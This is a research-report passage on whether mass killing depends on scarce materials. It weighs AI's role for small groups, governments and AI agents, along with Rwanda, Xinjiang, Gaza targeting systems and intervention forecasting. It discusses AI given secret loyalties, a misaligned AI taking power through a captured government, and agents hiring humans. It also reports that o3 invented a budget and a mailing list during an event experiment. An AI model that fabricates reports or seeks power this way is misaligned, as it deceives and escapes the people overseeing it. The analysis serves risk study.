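Schroeder and colleagues chose Mali as one of their two African cases because it has many of these weaknesses: an ongoing war, a weak press, foreign interference and several armed movements competing online. Those movements already have fighters, though, so they are more like a government than like a few people with computers.

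### A government or faction that already commands force

Ethiopia, the other African case, shows how AI might fit into an existing organization. During the civil war of 2020–22, the government and its supporters, including Ethiopians abroad, used Twitter to present the Tigray People's Liberation Front as a threat to the country's existence. The government has since built up what researchers call a "media army", along with paid activists and influencers. AI-generated images, songs and voices now promote Ethiopia's claim to a port on the Red Sea, and former officials have shared some of them.

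Schroeder and colleagues think AI will make such networks cheaper to run without replacing the people in them. They do not measure whether the new material has changed anyone's views or caused violence. The civil war ended in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, so generative AI could have done little to organize it.

#### Finding people and watching officials

Rwanda's government found most of its victims using identity cards, paper records and neighbours. AI would add more where the state has no list or where people have moved or gone into hiding, because software can combine phone, travel and camera records far faster than clerks can.

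China's government has interned hundreds of thousands of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang, and more than a million by many estimates. Police there collected data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and official records in a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which flagged people as suspicious. According to a leaked bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, the system flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them (64 per cent) to what they called "education and training". China says the camps were lawful vocational centres.

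The case involves mass detention, not mass killing, and calling the technology "AI" may overstate what it does. Human Rights Watch examined the police's mobile app and found that much of the flagging seemed to follow simple rules. Still, the state was selecting thousands of people and had somewhere to hold them, which is a large part of what the organizers of earlier killings needed.

Leaders could also use the same tools to monitor their own officials. The prefect of Butare resisted the killing for almost two weeks, and some of the policemen at Józefów slipped away from the shooting. A leader who could automatically check every official's messages and reports might notice such reluctance within hours. Refusal would then be less likely to spread, because others would have less time to see that someone had refused safely.

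Better monitoring might prevent some deaths too. A government with accurate information about crops would be less likely than Mao's to cause a famine by mistake, though it could also more easily prolong one on purpose.

#### Doing without reluctant people

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, make the strongest case that AI could free leaders from needing willing subordinates. Someone who wants to seize power today has to win over many people, or at least persuade them not to resist. In August 1991, for example, the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed after elite troops declined to storm the Russian parliament building. The report describes three ways in which very capable AI could remove this obstacle:

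- Leaders replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to them.
- The people who build an AI system give it a secret loyalty, which passes inspection and takes effect later.
- A few people get exclusive access to AI that is far better than humans at planning, persuasion, hacking and designing weapons.

The argument about seizing power applies fairly well to mass killing, although most coups are not followed by genocide. Organizers of mass killing have also depended on subordinates, any of whom might have refused, warned the victims or worked slowly.

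The argument has two main limits. The first is that it concerns AI systems more capable than people at most kinds of work, including soldiers' work, and replacing armed men would take machines that a government has to build or buy. The second concerns office work, which is much easier to automate. Officials in the historical cases did a lot of it, keeping registers, setting grain quotas and scheduling trains, but there is little sign that any of those campaigns stalled for lack of willing clerks. AI would make the most difference where many officials would refuse, which is more likely in a democracy with independent courts than in a dictatorship that has already purged its doubters.

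### AI-supported targeting in Gaza

Israel's use of AI in Gaza is the most disputed current case. After Hamas killed about 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023, Israel began a bombing campaign and ground invasion that killed tens of thousands of Palestinians. Radeljić (2026), in *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza*, accuses Israel of a "mode of technologically mediated extermination". He argues that AI systems used opaque data to classify people and buildings as targets, and that they let the state present civilian deaths as technical errors. He also argues that responsibility is spread among programmers, analysts, officers and politicians, so no one is fully responsible for the decision. If he is right about this, AI could help those who organize killing avoid punishment as well as select targets.

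His list of systems is too broad to support the whole accusation. It includes Iron Dome, which shoots down incoming rockets, and Pegasus, which is spyware for phones. Whether Israel's campaign amounts to genocide is also a separate question from whether AI helped to choose its targets. South Africa took the genocide question to the International Court of Justice in December 2023.

The more specific allegations come from +972 Magazine and Local Call, which interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers in 2024. They said a system called Lavender had scored Gaza's residents on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and had at one point marked as many as 37,000 of them as suspected members. Some said they spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. A second system, Where's Daddy?, alerted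 them when a man they were tracking had gone home, and they often bombed him there with his family. A third, the Gospel, recommended buildings as targets.

The Israeli military denies using AI to identify militants or to predict whether a person is one. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people to attack. It also says that analysts must examine each target independently, and that commanders weigh the expected harm to civilians before every strike.

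The Israeli military said in November 2023 that the Gospel, an AI system that suggests targets, helped it to produce targets quickly. Aviv Kochavi, who led the military until that January, said that it used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the machine produced 100 in a day during the 2021 war. Taken literally, that is more than 700 times the earlier rate. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military unit after finding evidence to support parts of a press report that the unit had used Microsoft's servers for mass surveillance of Palestinians' phone calls.

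No independent investigator has been able to check how carefully officers reviewed the software's suggestions, how many of them were wrong, or how many people would have lived if analysts had found targets by hand. Without the software, the military might have bombed just as heavily from worse lists. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether people still made the decisions, and much less about whether software helped to find targets. Israel killed largely with bombs and missiles, so Gaza is evidence about finding people, not about killing them by simple means.

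### An AI system that directs people

Amodei suggests that powerful AI might "simply pay" people to act for it. This no longer sounds far-fetched, since AI agents have already organized public events and offered people money for errands.

AI Village is a public experiment run by AI Digest in which several AI agents each have a computer and share a group chat. In 2025, four of the agents chose the goal of writing a story and celebrating it with 100 people. AI Village's *The Story of the World’s First AI-Organized Event* reports that 23 people came to the event in a San Francisco park on 18 June. The agents had made a website, slides and a sign-up form, and recruited a host through Twitter.

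The agents had also wasted a lot of time. OpenAI's o3, which was in charge of finding a venue, invented a budget and emailed one venue in 26 days. It then invented a mailing list of 93 people, and the agents searched four days for it even though humans repeatedly told them it did not exist. The experiment's staff eventually told them to give up on venues and choose a park.

A year later newer models tried again, with $1,000 and a week of help from Larissa Schiavo, the event organizer who had hosted the first gathering. They had far less trouble planning, and held the event in a hired venue five days after starting. More than 70 people said they would come, but only 15 did, according to AI Digest's *Organise an event!* (2026). One agent took 69 seconds to respond to its cue, and another fell silent twice. When a guest held up a coat hanger, three agents confidently identified it as three different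 things. This account comes from an AI-written summary that carries a warning about possible errors.

The two attendance figures are too small to show a trend. But the planning improved much more than the turnout, and a human still signed the rental agreement, did the shopping and ran the event.

RentAHuman, a website that launched in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people directly. One of its first listings offered $100 to hold up a sign saying that an AI had paid for it. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* judged the site probably a gimmick. RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* now advertises more than 787,000 profiles, but a profile shows only that someone signed up.

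Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected 303 listings two weeks after the launch. Software had posted 99 of them, though people may have been instructing the software. The typical offer was $25 per worker, and requesters had filled very few of the places. At the end of May, YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, found 779 listings for actual tasks, about half of which involved doing something in the physical world. Only 72 were labelled as coming from an agent or bot, and these came from 20 account names. Requesters had already cancelled more than half of all the listings he collected, and two rival sites were nearly empty.

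These figures don't show that the agents' share fell from a third to a tenth, because the site's labels in May may have missed many agents. In February the site had labelled 300 of the 303 requesters as human, including every one that posted through software. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, warns against generalizing from one site until researchers have repeated the measurements elsewhere. In October, *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) still described the site's success as "symbolic for now".

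Even a successful market for errands would be a poor way to recruit killers. Mehta and Deshkumar point out that workers see only their own task and not its purpose, so someone might help with a crime without knowing it, for example by collecting a parcel. But a person told to attack a neighbour knows what he is doing, and knows that the requester can't protect him from the police.

#### Whether governments would stop its followers

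A common objection to this fear is that governments would stop an AI system's followers. As soon as the followers began killing on its orders, the police or the army would pursue them as terrorists. No cult would have as many weapons as the United States, Russia or China. If the system tried to build machines to do the killing, people would notice the factories and the supplies going into them.

The objection is convincing for agents like today's, which struggled to gather enough people to fill a room, but less so as a general rule, because governments can be slow to respond or too weak to do so. The Islamic State held territory for about five years, even though several of the world's strongest armies were fighting it for most of that time.

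One reply is that a beginner can be sure of losing to Garry Kasparov at chess without being able to predict the winning move, so failing to imagine how a far more intelligent system would win is no reason to feel safe. This is a fair answer to anyone who demands a detailed plan before taking the risk seriously. But it assumes that the system would outmatch humans at fighting and organizing people as much as Kasparov outmatches a beginner at chess, which is the point in dispute. The comparison also ignores that chess players start with equal pieces, while the AI system would start without an army.

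A better reply is that the system might not have to fight a government, because it could act through one. In the discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argues that a person who used AI to take over a country would make it very easy for a misaligned system (one whose goals differ from its user's) to take power. The would-be ruler would have to trust the AI with the takeover and could not easily use other people to control it. The system would then command the government forces that were supposed to stop its followers.

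People who make the objection sometimes accept this possibility but regard the result as just one more dictatorship. That is not very reassuring, because dictatorships caused millions of deaths in Cambodia, Ukraine and China.

### Which actor gains most

The table lists what AI might change for each actor. It omits war and upheaval because nobody has shown that AI can start a crisis, though propaganda may make one worse.

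| Requirement | Small group without a state | Government or armed faction | AI system directing people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders who choose to kill | Already has them | AI does not supply them | It would need this goal itself |
| Armed core | Still missing | Has one, and might manage with fewer people | Missing unless it takes over someone else's |
| Impunity | Still missing | Usually has it where it rules | Missing unless it acts through a state |
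| Finding and holding victims | Finding may get easier, holding does not | Finding gets much faster, holding still takes armed people | The same as for a small group |
| Recruits or compliant bystanders | Cheap contact with strangers, no proven recruits for violence | Could watch officials more closely and replace some | Has attracted small audiences and offered money for errands |

The same help can matter far more to a government than to a small group. As an invented example, suppose a campaign of killing needs 60,000 people and software can take over 15,000 of their jobs, most of them in offices. A government with 50,000 willing people would be 10,000 short without the software and have more than enough with it. A group of 50 would still be 44,950 short, and more than 41,000 short even if it gained the 3,200 recruits in the most generous version of the earlier estimate.

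Many governments would have had enough people to carry out mass killing without AI. The Rwandan, Soviet and Khmer Rouge leaders did, and AI would have helped them to work faster or miss fewer victims. It would make a bigger difference to a ruler who wants to kill but can't get enough people to cooperate. Nobody knows how many such rulers there are, since a massacre that officials quietly refuse to carry out may leave no record.

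The strongest evidence that AI really helps organizers comes from governments using it to find and sort people. The Chinese police and the Israeli military have both used software for this on a large scale, and some of the evidence comes from their own documents and statements. It shows that the software let them select people or targets much faster, but not how many more people died because of it. For small groups, there is good evidence that AI can change people's opinions, but almost none that it can turn them into fighters. For AI systems acting on their own, the only evidence so far is two modest parties and a website with more applicants than jobs. The most important change would be if rulers no longer needed willing officials and soldiers, but that is still a prediction. No government is known to have tried to kill without them.

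## Does the counterexample defeat the chokepoint argument?

Governments have killed hundreds of thousands or millions of people without AI or any scarce material, while no small group has killed nearly as many. The chokepoint argument therefore fails as a claim about every actor, though it still holds for small groups under a condition that its defenders rarely mention.

### Premise by premise

The argument's premise, that large-scale killing needs something far deadlier than the unaided human body, is false for states. If machetes and clubs caused 54.7 per cent of the deaths in Rwanda, they killed about 307,000 people on the lower of Verpoorten's estimates of the toll. The weapon figures are doubtful. The same share of the lowest total in circulation (200,000) is about 109,000, which is still above the working threshold for mass killing. In Cambodia, about 800,000 people died of hunger,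 overwork and untreated disease under guards who needed nothing deadlier than ordinary guns.

A defender could weaken the premise to say that killers need at least firearms. That may well be true, since men with guns often stood beside the crowds with machetes. But nobody could have stopped these killings by guarding the supply of guns to a state, because governments already have plenty. The Small Arms Survey, a research centre in Geneva, estimated in 2018 that there were about a billion firearms in the world.

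The next premise, that there are few sources of mass death, is almost unaffected. Adding organized people and hunger to bombs, poisons and germs makes a list of only five. But the historical cases showed that outsiders have no material they could withhold to prevent killing by either of the two added sources. So the premise that each source depends on something someone other than the killer can control is also false for states.

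The chokepoint argument's conclusion is false, as well as its premise, because guarding materials could not have prevented the mass deaths in Rwanda, Cambodia and the great famines. The false premise alone would show only that the argument fails to prove its conclusion.

The small-group version of the argument needs only the more modest premise that a few people can't kill 100,000 others without an extraordinary weapon. Dividing 100,000 by the size of the group shows how secure that premise is for groups of different sizes.

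| Size of group | Victims per member to reach 100,000 deaths |
|---|---|
| 50 | 2,000 |
| 500 | 200 |
| 1,700 (the militiamen trained for Kigali) | 59 |
| 50,000 | 2 |

Reserve Police Battalion 101 shot or deported about 166 people for each of its men over 16 months, with the support of the German state. Fifty people with hand tools would each have to kill 12 times as many without that support, so the premise very likely holds for them. It is less certain for 1,700 armed men, who would need a lower rate than the battalion's. An army and police force would stop them by fighting back. The small-group version of the argument therefore depends on a working state that opposes the group, which Punjab did not have in 1947.

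The lack of precedent is a poor reason to dismiss mobilization by small groups, since no small group has killed 100,000 people with a germ or a nuclear bomb either. The better reason to worry more about germs is that a contagious one copies itself without anybody's agreement. Recruits can bring in other recruits, but each has to keep cooperating, and any of them might go to the police.

### Is organization a chokepoint?

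One reply is that the killers in these cases also faced a chokepoint, because they all needed a state, an army or something similar. Organization is a chokepoint only if it is scarce and someone other than the killer can control it.

Organization on this scale is scarce, and few people control it. The world has about 200 governments and a number of armed movements that hold territory, and building a new one is much harder than buying a machete. But in Rwanda and Cambodia, the killers themselves were in control. A government that owns plutonium can refuse to sell it to a terrorist, but nobody could refuse the Khmer Rouge the use of their own army. Outsiders took these organizations away from the killers only by defeating them in war, as Vietnam did in Cambodia in January 1979.

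A small group, by contrast, lacks an organization, and the governments that have one will usually use it against the group. Organization therefore works quite well as a chokepoint against small groups and hardly at all against governments. This supports the conclusion of the small-group version of the argument, but for a different reason. A group with machetes fails because soldiers and police obey a state that wants to stop it. If that state collapses or takes the group's side, the barrier disappears even though the group has acquired no new material.

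The people inside an organization can also control it by refusing to do their part. In *Reflections on Violence* (1969), the political philosopher Hannah Arendt argued that no government has ever rested on the means of violence alone, and that even a totalitarian ruler needs secret police and informers. She thought slave owners controlled slaves who outnumbered them because the owners were organized and stood together, not because they had better weapons. *Repressive agent defections* (2019), which uses a mathematical model of repression, likewise starts from the fact that leaders can't repress people alone and depend on agents who may shirk.

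In *Violence*, Bernstein recalls that Arendt praised Denmark as a rare success for non-violent resistance during the Second World War. When Germany moved to deport the country's Jews in October 1943, Danes hid them and took more than 7,000 across the water to Sweden. The Germans deported fewer than 500. But Denmark had a neutral neighbour a few miles away, and Germany had governed it more lightly than it governed Poland. Arendt did not think the method would work everywhere. She wrote that if Gandhi had faced Stalin or Hitler instead of the British, the result would have been "massacre and submission".

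### Three thought experiments

"Organization" covers several things that usually occur together, including willing people, obedient soldiers and shared expectations. Imaginary cases can separate them.

A speaker who could convince anyone of anything in an hour might start with no armed followers, but if she could talk to whomever she liked, she would soon gain them just by convincing a general. To see what persuading ordinary people achieves by itself, we have to assume that soldiers, police and officials never listen to her.

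Suppose she wins over 50,000 farmers, about as many as the soldiers and militiamen who came into Rwanda's villages from outside. They own machetes and are willing to kill, and each would need to kill only two people. But the army still opposes them, and the victims can run to it for protection. A weak army might lose to 50,000 determined people, but a strong one would probably stop them early.

This case separates persuasion from armed protection. It suggests that whom an AI system can persuade matters more than how many, since a few commanders could matter more than tens of thousands of civilians. The experiments on AI persuasion measured average effects on members of the public, few of whom command other people, so they provide little evidence about whether an AI adviser could persuade a president or a general to order a massacre.

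If a ruler with 100,000 soldiers and full armouries orders a massacre and the soldiers refuse, nobody dies, even though he has all the weapons he could want. This case separates the effect of obedience from the effect of materials. Something similar happened in the Philippines in February 1986, when commanders loyal to President Ferdinand Marcos ordered a marine colonel to shell a camp where rebel soldiers were sheltering among huge crowds of civilians. The colonel stalled and never fired, and Marcos fled the country the next day.

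In *Collective Action and Constraints on Repression at the Endgame*, Tiberiu Dragu and Yonatan Lupu use game theory to show that once opposition to a regime is strong enough, repression can become a coordination problem, in which soldiers are more likely to disobey if they expect other soldiers to disobey. A leader who foresees this is less likely to order repression.

A simpler calculation than theirs shows why. Suppose a soldier expects a share p of the force to obey, and weighs three costs:

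- c is his punishment for refusing if everyone else obeys.
- d is the price of obeying if everyone else refuses, such as a trial after the ruler falls.
- m is how much he hates the task itself.

If the punishment and the price rise and fall in proportion to the number of others who obey or refuse, he obeys when:

cp > d(1 − p) + m

which is the same as:

p > (d + m) / (c + d)

With invented values of c = 10, d = 5 and m = 1, he obeys if he expects more than 40 per cent of the force to obey. Soldiers like him might all obey or all refuse, depending on what they expect of one another.

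This restraint is probably weakest where the victims are a small minority. They can't bring down the ruler, so a soldier who kills them runs little risk of a trial even if some of his comrades refuse. If d falls to zero and the other values stay the same, he obeys even when he expects only 10 per cent of the others to obey. Dragu and Lupu's result concerns regimes facing powerful opposition, so it fits Marcos in 1986 better than it fits a government persecuting a small, unarmed group.

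The risk of disobedience does not always make a leader cautious. *Repressive agent defections* presents a model in which leaders have a reason to repress, because repression can make their hold on power look more secure than it is and so discourage their agents from deserting.

Soldiers who privately dislike an order may each believe they are alone. Persuasion's *Why Authoritarians Fear Common Knowledge* describes the same problem among citizens who hide their opinions from a regime. They may not know that most people share their discontent until a public demonstration shows them. Soldiers reason similarly during coups, according to the political scientist Naunihal Singh. In an interview quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Why Twitter Isn’t Good for Coups* (2019), he explains that they choose sides mainly to avoid fighting one another, so a plotter tries to convince them that the whole army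 already supports him. In WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumer's Handbook*, Singh adds that this is why plotters seize television and radio stations.

Seizing a broadcaster is not enough to make a coup succeed, though. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, a review of Singh's book, objects that the plotters in Turkey in 2016 took over the state broadcaster and other media but still failed. President Erdoğan had appeared on television by video call and asked people to go into the streets, so soldiers and the public had rival accounts of who was winning.

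The third imaginary case removes the public channel. A system sends ten million people a private message urging them to attack some group. Each message convinces its reader, but no recipient knows whether anyone else received one or what the others will do.

Recipients who would attack only alongside others stay home, like the villagers whom a propagandist visited in secret. The rare people who would attack alone may do so. If there were 500 of them, an invented number, each would have to kill 200 people to reach 100,000 deaths, and the police would be looking for them after the first attacks.

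In this case, each person is convinced privately, without a shared expectation that the others will act. The system could tell each person that ten million others have the same message, but a liar could tell one person the same thing, so recipients would need some reason to believe it. They would not need perfect common knowledge, since being fairly confident about the others is often enough in practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) describes weaker versions for situations in which the strict kind seems impossible. People might gain that confidence by comparing phones or seeing reports of the first attacks, but by then the messages would no longer be private, and the police and the intended victims would know about them too.

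A 2013 experiment in a Mexican village gives the idea some support. Some households received a soap opera condemning violence against women on a CD, to hear privately, while others could hear it over the village loudspeaker or at a community meeting. According to Michael Chwe, in *Mark Zuckerberg wants people to understand common knowledge*, the programme seemed to work only when people knew that others were hearing it. Those invited to the meeting were 20 percentage points more likely than those with the CD to sign a petition for a women's support group. The two sets of households lived in different parts of the village, which might explain some of the difference. Signing a petition against violence is also very different from taking part in violence.

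### Slow, visible and tied to a territory

Another objection is that mobilization takes years and is visible to others. When Hitler joined what became the Nazi Party in 1919, it had a few dozen members, and he did not become chancellor until 1933. Pol Pot became leader of Cambodia's communists in 1963, and his forces captured Phnom Penh 12 years later. A movement that has to recruit thousands of people gives its opponents far more time to respond than someone who makes a germ in a private laboratory.

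Mobilizing many people is slow and hard to hide, which is a good reason to worry less about small groups with machetes than about small groups with germs. Mobilization still belongs on the list of routes to mass killing, because nuclear weapons programmes are also slow and hard to hide, and everyone includes those. North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006, more than ten years after international inspectors found discrepancies in its declarations. Visibility helps only if somebody acts on it, and warnings of mass killing have often brought no action. A government with officials and militias already in place can also start very quickly, as Rwanda's did.

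The examples of Hitler and Pol Pot also show that the small-group version is ambiguous. Neither man's early followers could have killed 100,000 people, but both movements killed far more than that after taking over a state. The examples are consistent with a claim about what a group can do while it is small, but they refute the idea that a group too small to be dangerous now will never become dangerous.

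A further objection is that these methods may not be able to cause extinction, the outcome many writers on AI risk care about most. Organizers can kill with ordinary tools or hunger only where they can send people or control the food. The Khmer Rouge regime caused the deaths of about 21 per cent of those at risk in almost four years. A regime with the same death rate would have to rule about 70 per cent of humanity (15 ÷ 21) to kill 15 per cent of the world's population, Bostrom's threshold for the devastation of civilization. Even on the highest estimate, China's famine killed about 1.5 per cent of the world's population at the time.

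The objection holds for extinction, because the killers have to stay alive to continue and so could never kill everyone by these means. But the chokepoint argument is about mass casualties, and killings within a single country can easily reach that scale.

The territorial limit also depends on power staying divided among many governments. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that AI could, in the extreme case, concentrate almost all global power in one country, one company or even one person. No border would then confine a killing campaign, and no foreign army would be left to end it. This danger is much more speculative than another massacre inside one country. Mitchell Porter, commenting on YonatanK's forum post *$500 bounty for engagement on asymmetric AI risk* (2025), likewise writes that AI-assisted war or genocide "feels more likely" than a small clique using AI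 to wipe out everybody else. He gives no probability, but the historical record of wars and genocides supports his view.

### What AI adds if governments can already do it

If governments need no scarce materials and already have soldiers, then for the most part AI has little to offer a ruler whose soldiers would obey anyway. The worry is about the ruler in the second thought experiment, whose soldiers refuse.

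*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) identifies two ways human security forces restrain a government. They can refuse particular orders. They can also overthrow the government, or let others do so, if it does too much harm to them or to the part of the population they come from. AI that did the work of soldiers and police would weaken both restraints.

This fear is older than modern AI. Arendt thought that only robot soldiers, which might let one man with a button "destroy whomever he pleases", could free rulers from needing human support. She also quoted a prediction that such machines would make human soldiers completely obsolete "within a very few years". That was in 1969, so similar predictions now call for caution.

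A ruler with robots would still need people to build, program and maintain them. Roger Berkowitz accepts this in the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013), but argues that programmers and electricians can justify their jobs to themselves far more easily than soldiers who kill. That seems right. Their position resembles that of the Soviet official who took grain without having to watch anyone starve. Engineers can also refuse, but they would have to do so before the machines were finished, when the purpose might be less obvious.

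The restraint could fail well before machines replaced every soldier. In the earlier calculation, soldiers obeyed if they expected more than 40 per cent of the force to do so. If machines that never refused made up half of the force, every human soldier would know that at least half would obey, and so would obey too. Nobody knows the real threshold, and soldiers might hate the task more than the example assumes, but a ruler may still only need to replace enough soldiers to change what the rest expect.

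This point has limited weight. Refusal did not prevent any of the large killings in this report, because the organizers found enough people who would cooperate. Removing refusal as a restraint matters only in countries where it would have worked.

The other reason is that a ruler who replaces soldiers with machines no longer relies only on simple means, and foreign suppliers may be able to stop him. The chokepoint argument is therefore more plausible in the case where AI would help him most. It applies less to a large state that makes its own parts. It hardly applies to software for finding victims or watching officials, since governments can run this on computers they already own.

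### Stretching the word "chokepoint"

A defender could try to save the universal version by widening "chokepoint" to include political conditions. Mass killing would then still depend on a few chokepoints, such as leaders who want it, soldiers who obey and neighbours who do not intervene. The claim is probably true on this definition, but partly because almost any disaster depends on something that somebody could have prevented.

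The original argument was valuable because it implied that governments needed to control only a short list of things. Highly enriched uranium suits this approach because very few people have a legitimate use for it and inspectors can detect and count it. DNA synthesis is harder to control because most orders are legitimate, but suppliers can still compare each order with known dangerous sequences. An obedient civil service has no comparable feature to screen for. The officials who called Rwandans out to kill had earlier called them out to dig ditches, and a country can't shut down its local government as a precaution.

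Political conditions are also poor predictors of where mass killing will happen. Harff's model used six of them to assess countries already in upheaval, and about half of the cases it flagged as dangerous had no genocide or politicide. A false alarm about a government could lead to sanctions or an invasion, whereas one about a DNA order delays a laboratory for a few days. Even when the alarm is correct, outsiders can't simply withhold a condition such as autocracy or an old ideology from a country that already has it.

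Some political conditions might be specific enough to guard. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that countries could insist that their adversaries keep humans in control of military systems. It also asks whether AI systems that control dangerous weapons can leave room for people to disobey, and whether anyone should build them if they can't. Such a rule would protect the restraint that the refusing army illustrates. But compliance would be harder to verify than the number of missiles a country has, because an inspector can't easily tell whether an officer is able to stop a machine, or whether a software update has since removed that ability. The rule would also need the consent of the governments it is meant to restrain, whereas a supplier can refuse to sell uranium without the buyer's consent.

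The argument is therefore clearer if "chokepoint" means only things that someone can withhold, and obedience, impunity and public expectations are treated as a separate problem. Guarding DNA synthesis is worth doing because it can make it harder for a small group to kill with a germ, even though it would not have saved anyone in Rwanda.

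## Prevention where there is no material to control

When outsiders can't withhold anything the killers need, they have to deal with the killers themselves. Soldiers can protect the victims, forecasters can warn where killing is likely, and courts can punish people who call for it. AI companies and the governments that regulate them also have to decide whether mobilization for violence is a danger worth testing for.

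### Could troops have saved Rwanda's Tutsi?

In January 1994, Dallaire warned UN headquarters about a cache of at least 135 weapons and the 1,700 trained men. He wanted to seize the weapons within 36 hours, although he admitted that the informant might be leading him into a trap. Headquarters refused and told him to take the allegations to President Habyarimana. In February it allowed him to raid caches, but only with the Rwandan police, who tipped off the extremists. By mid-March his force had captured 16 weapons and 100 grenades. The government had imported about 20,000 rifles and 500,000 machetes over the previous two years, so seizing the original cache would have removed very few of the available weapons.

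Rogall reports that Dallaire also insisted that 5,000 to 8,000 well-equipped troops could have prevented the genocide by stopping the soldiers and militias in Kigali and other cities from spreading through the country. But the political scientist Alan Kuperman argues in *The Limits of Humanitarian Intervention* that even if Western leaders had ordered an intervention as soon as they knew of a nationwide genocide, it would have come too late for at least three-quarters of the roughly 500,000 Tutsi who died.

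Kuperman bases part of his case on the speed of the killing. By 21 April attackers had destroyed most of the places where Tutsi had gathered for safety, and perhaps 250,000 people were dead. Early press reports described a civil war, mostly in Kigali, and as late as 18 April put the dead at about 20,000. Kuperman therefore thinks President Clinton could not have known about the genocide until around 20 April.

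The rest of his case is about transport. He estimates that stopping the killing everywhere would have taken about 13,500 American troops with 26,550 tons of equipment. Rwanda has no coast and few airfields. At an optimistic 800 tons a day, the airlift alone would have taken 33 days, although the first units could have started work much sooner. He compares three options:

| Intervention ordered around 20 April | When large-scale killing ends | Tutsi saved |
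|---|---|---|
| 13,500 troops across the whole country | 15 to 25 May | 125,000 |
| 6,000 troops in the south and west, away from the civil war | 11 May, in that zone only | 100,000 |
| Air power from neighbouring countries | Uncertain | 75,000, if it prevented half of the later deaths |

These figures are a poor argument for doing nothing. The largest force might have saved 125,000 people, which is more than the working threshold for mass killing.

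In *Shame; Rationalizing Western Apathy on Rwanda* (2000), the historian Alison Des Forges replied that American officials knew within two days, not two weeks, that extremists with an openly genocidal agenda had murdered the country's legitimate authorities. If Clinton had sent Kuperman's largest force on 8 April, everything in Kuperman's timetable would have happened 12 days earlier, and the large-scale killing would have ended between 3 and 13 May. But Kuperman estimates that only about 150,000 of the eventual victims were still alive in late April, so sending the force earlier would probably have saved at most 25,000 more people. The date matters a great deal for judging American officials, but less for the outcome if the troops had to come from the United States and secure Kigali before moving into the countryside.

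Rogall argues that stopping the killing would not have required occupying the countryside, because the men who spread it started out in the cities. He estimates that stopping about 50,000 of these men would have cut the number of perpetrators by 83 per cent. If each of them killed five times as many people as other perpetrators, deaths would have fallen by almost 90 per cent. The American Economic Association's summary of his work suggests that blocking strategic roads in time might also have made a large difference.

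Military intervention depends on stopping the men before they set out. By Kuperman's account of Rwanda, local militias began attacking Tutsi on 7 April 1994, but crowds sheltering in churches and schools could often hold them off with stones until soldiers and police arrived with guns and grenades. In most of the country, that had happened by about 13 April. An intervention against the armed men therefore had roughly a week to do the most good, and Kuperman thinks even a light American brigade would have needed about that long to begin operations.

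Only the 2,500 UN peacekeepers and the Western troops sent to evacuate foreigners were close enough to act that week. About 1,000 of the evacuation troops were in Kigali, and another 1,100 were in reserve less than two hours away by air. Kuperman thinks these forces were too small and poorly equipped to fight the several thousand Rwandan troops in the capital. Even Dallaire's 8,000 troops would have faced about six times as many soldiers and militiamen across the country, though Rogall notes that many of those men were badly armed.

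The two sides come closest to agreeing about what could have been done before the president's plane came down. Kuperman accepts that about 5,000 well-equipped troops, already in Kigali and authorized to use force, might have deterred the genocide. Belgium asked the Security Council for reinforcements in January and February 1994, but the United States and Britain blocked the request, citing the cost and the danger to peacekeepers.

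Small forces saved some people. Human Rights Watch credits peacekeepers who acted on their own initiative with protecting thousands, and the killers generally avoided large massacres in front of foreigners. Human Rights Watch also argues that the organizers used two weeks of international inaction to convince doubters that nobody would stop them. If so, a public commitment to intervene might have strengthened officials who were still resisting the killing, as the prefect of Butare did until 18 April. Kuperman expects that an announcement would have made the killers hurry, as they did when the rebel army approached. Both effects are plausible, and nobody can measure which would have been stronger.

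### Forecasting where killing will start

To send troops months in advance, governments have to know where to send them. The Early Warning Project, which the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum runs with Dartmouth College, ranks countries by their risk of a new mass killing. It defines a mass killing as armed groups deliberately killing at least 1,000 civilians in their own country within a year because the victims belong to a particular group. That is a hundredth of this report's working threshold of 100,000 deaths, so the project's definition includes episodes far smaller than the Rwandan genocide.

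The Early Warning Project's *Countries at Risk for Intrastate Mass Killing 2024–25* (2024) explains the method. Researchers collect more than 30 facts about each country, such as its population, recent coups and limits on free discussion. They then fit a logistic regression to data going back to 1960. In simplified form, it estimates the probability p that a new mass killing will begin within two years:

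log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each x is one of the facts, and each b is the weight that best fits the historical record. The fitting method also shrinks the weights of facts that add little, often to zero, so that the model doesn't fit every coincidence in that record.

The average probability for 2024–25 was 1.6 per cent, and only Chad, Sudan, Myanmar and Pakistan exceeded 10 per cent. In the next edition, India ranked fourth with 7.5 per cent, the highest risk for any country without a mass killing already under way, according to The Wire's *India Among Top Countries at Risk of Mass Atrocities*.

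The Early Warning Project's *Accuracy of Our Forecasting Model* tests the 2020 version of the model by generating the forecasts it would have made each year since 1994. Of the 33 new mass killings in that time, 21 (64 per cent) happened in countries on the model's list of the 30 most at risk. A random list of 30 from about 160 countries would have covered about 19 per cent. Missing data caused three of the 12 misses, including Syria in 2011.

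The model is much worse at predicting which of the listed countries will have a mass killing. If a risk of 4 per cent or more counts as a warning, it produces about twenty false alarms for every correct one. Some of these false alarms are not really mistakes. The model gave Sierra Leone a risk of 10 to 25 per cent for most of a decade, which still meant that a new mass killing would probably not happen. But a government that wanted to station 5,000 troops in advance would have to choose among about thirty countries, of which one or two would probably need them.

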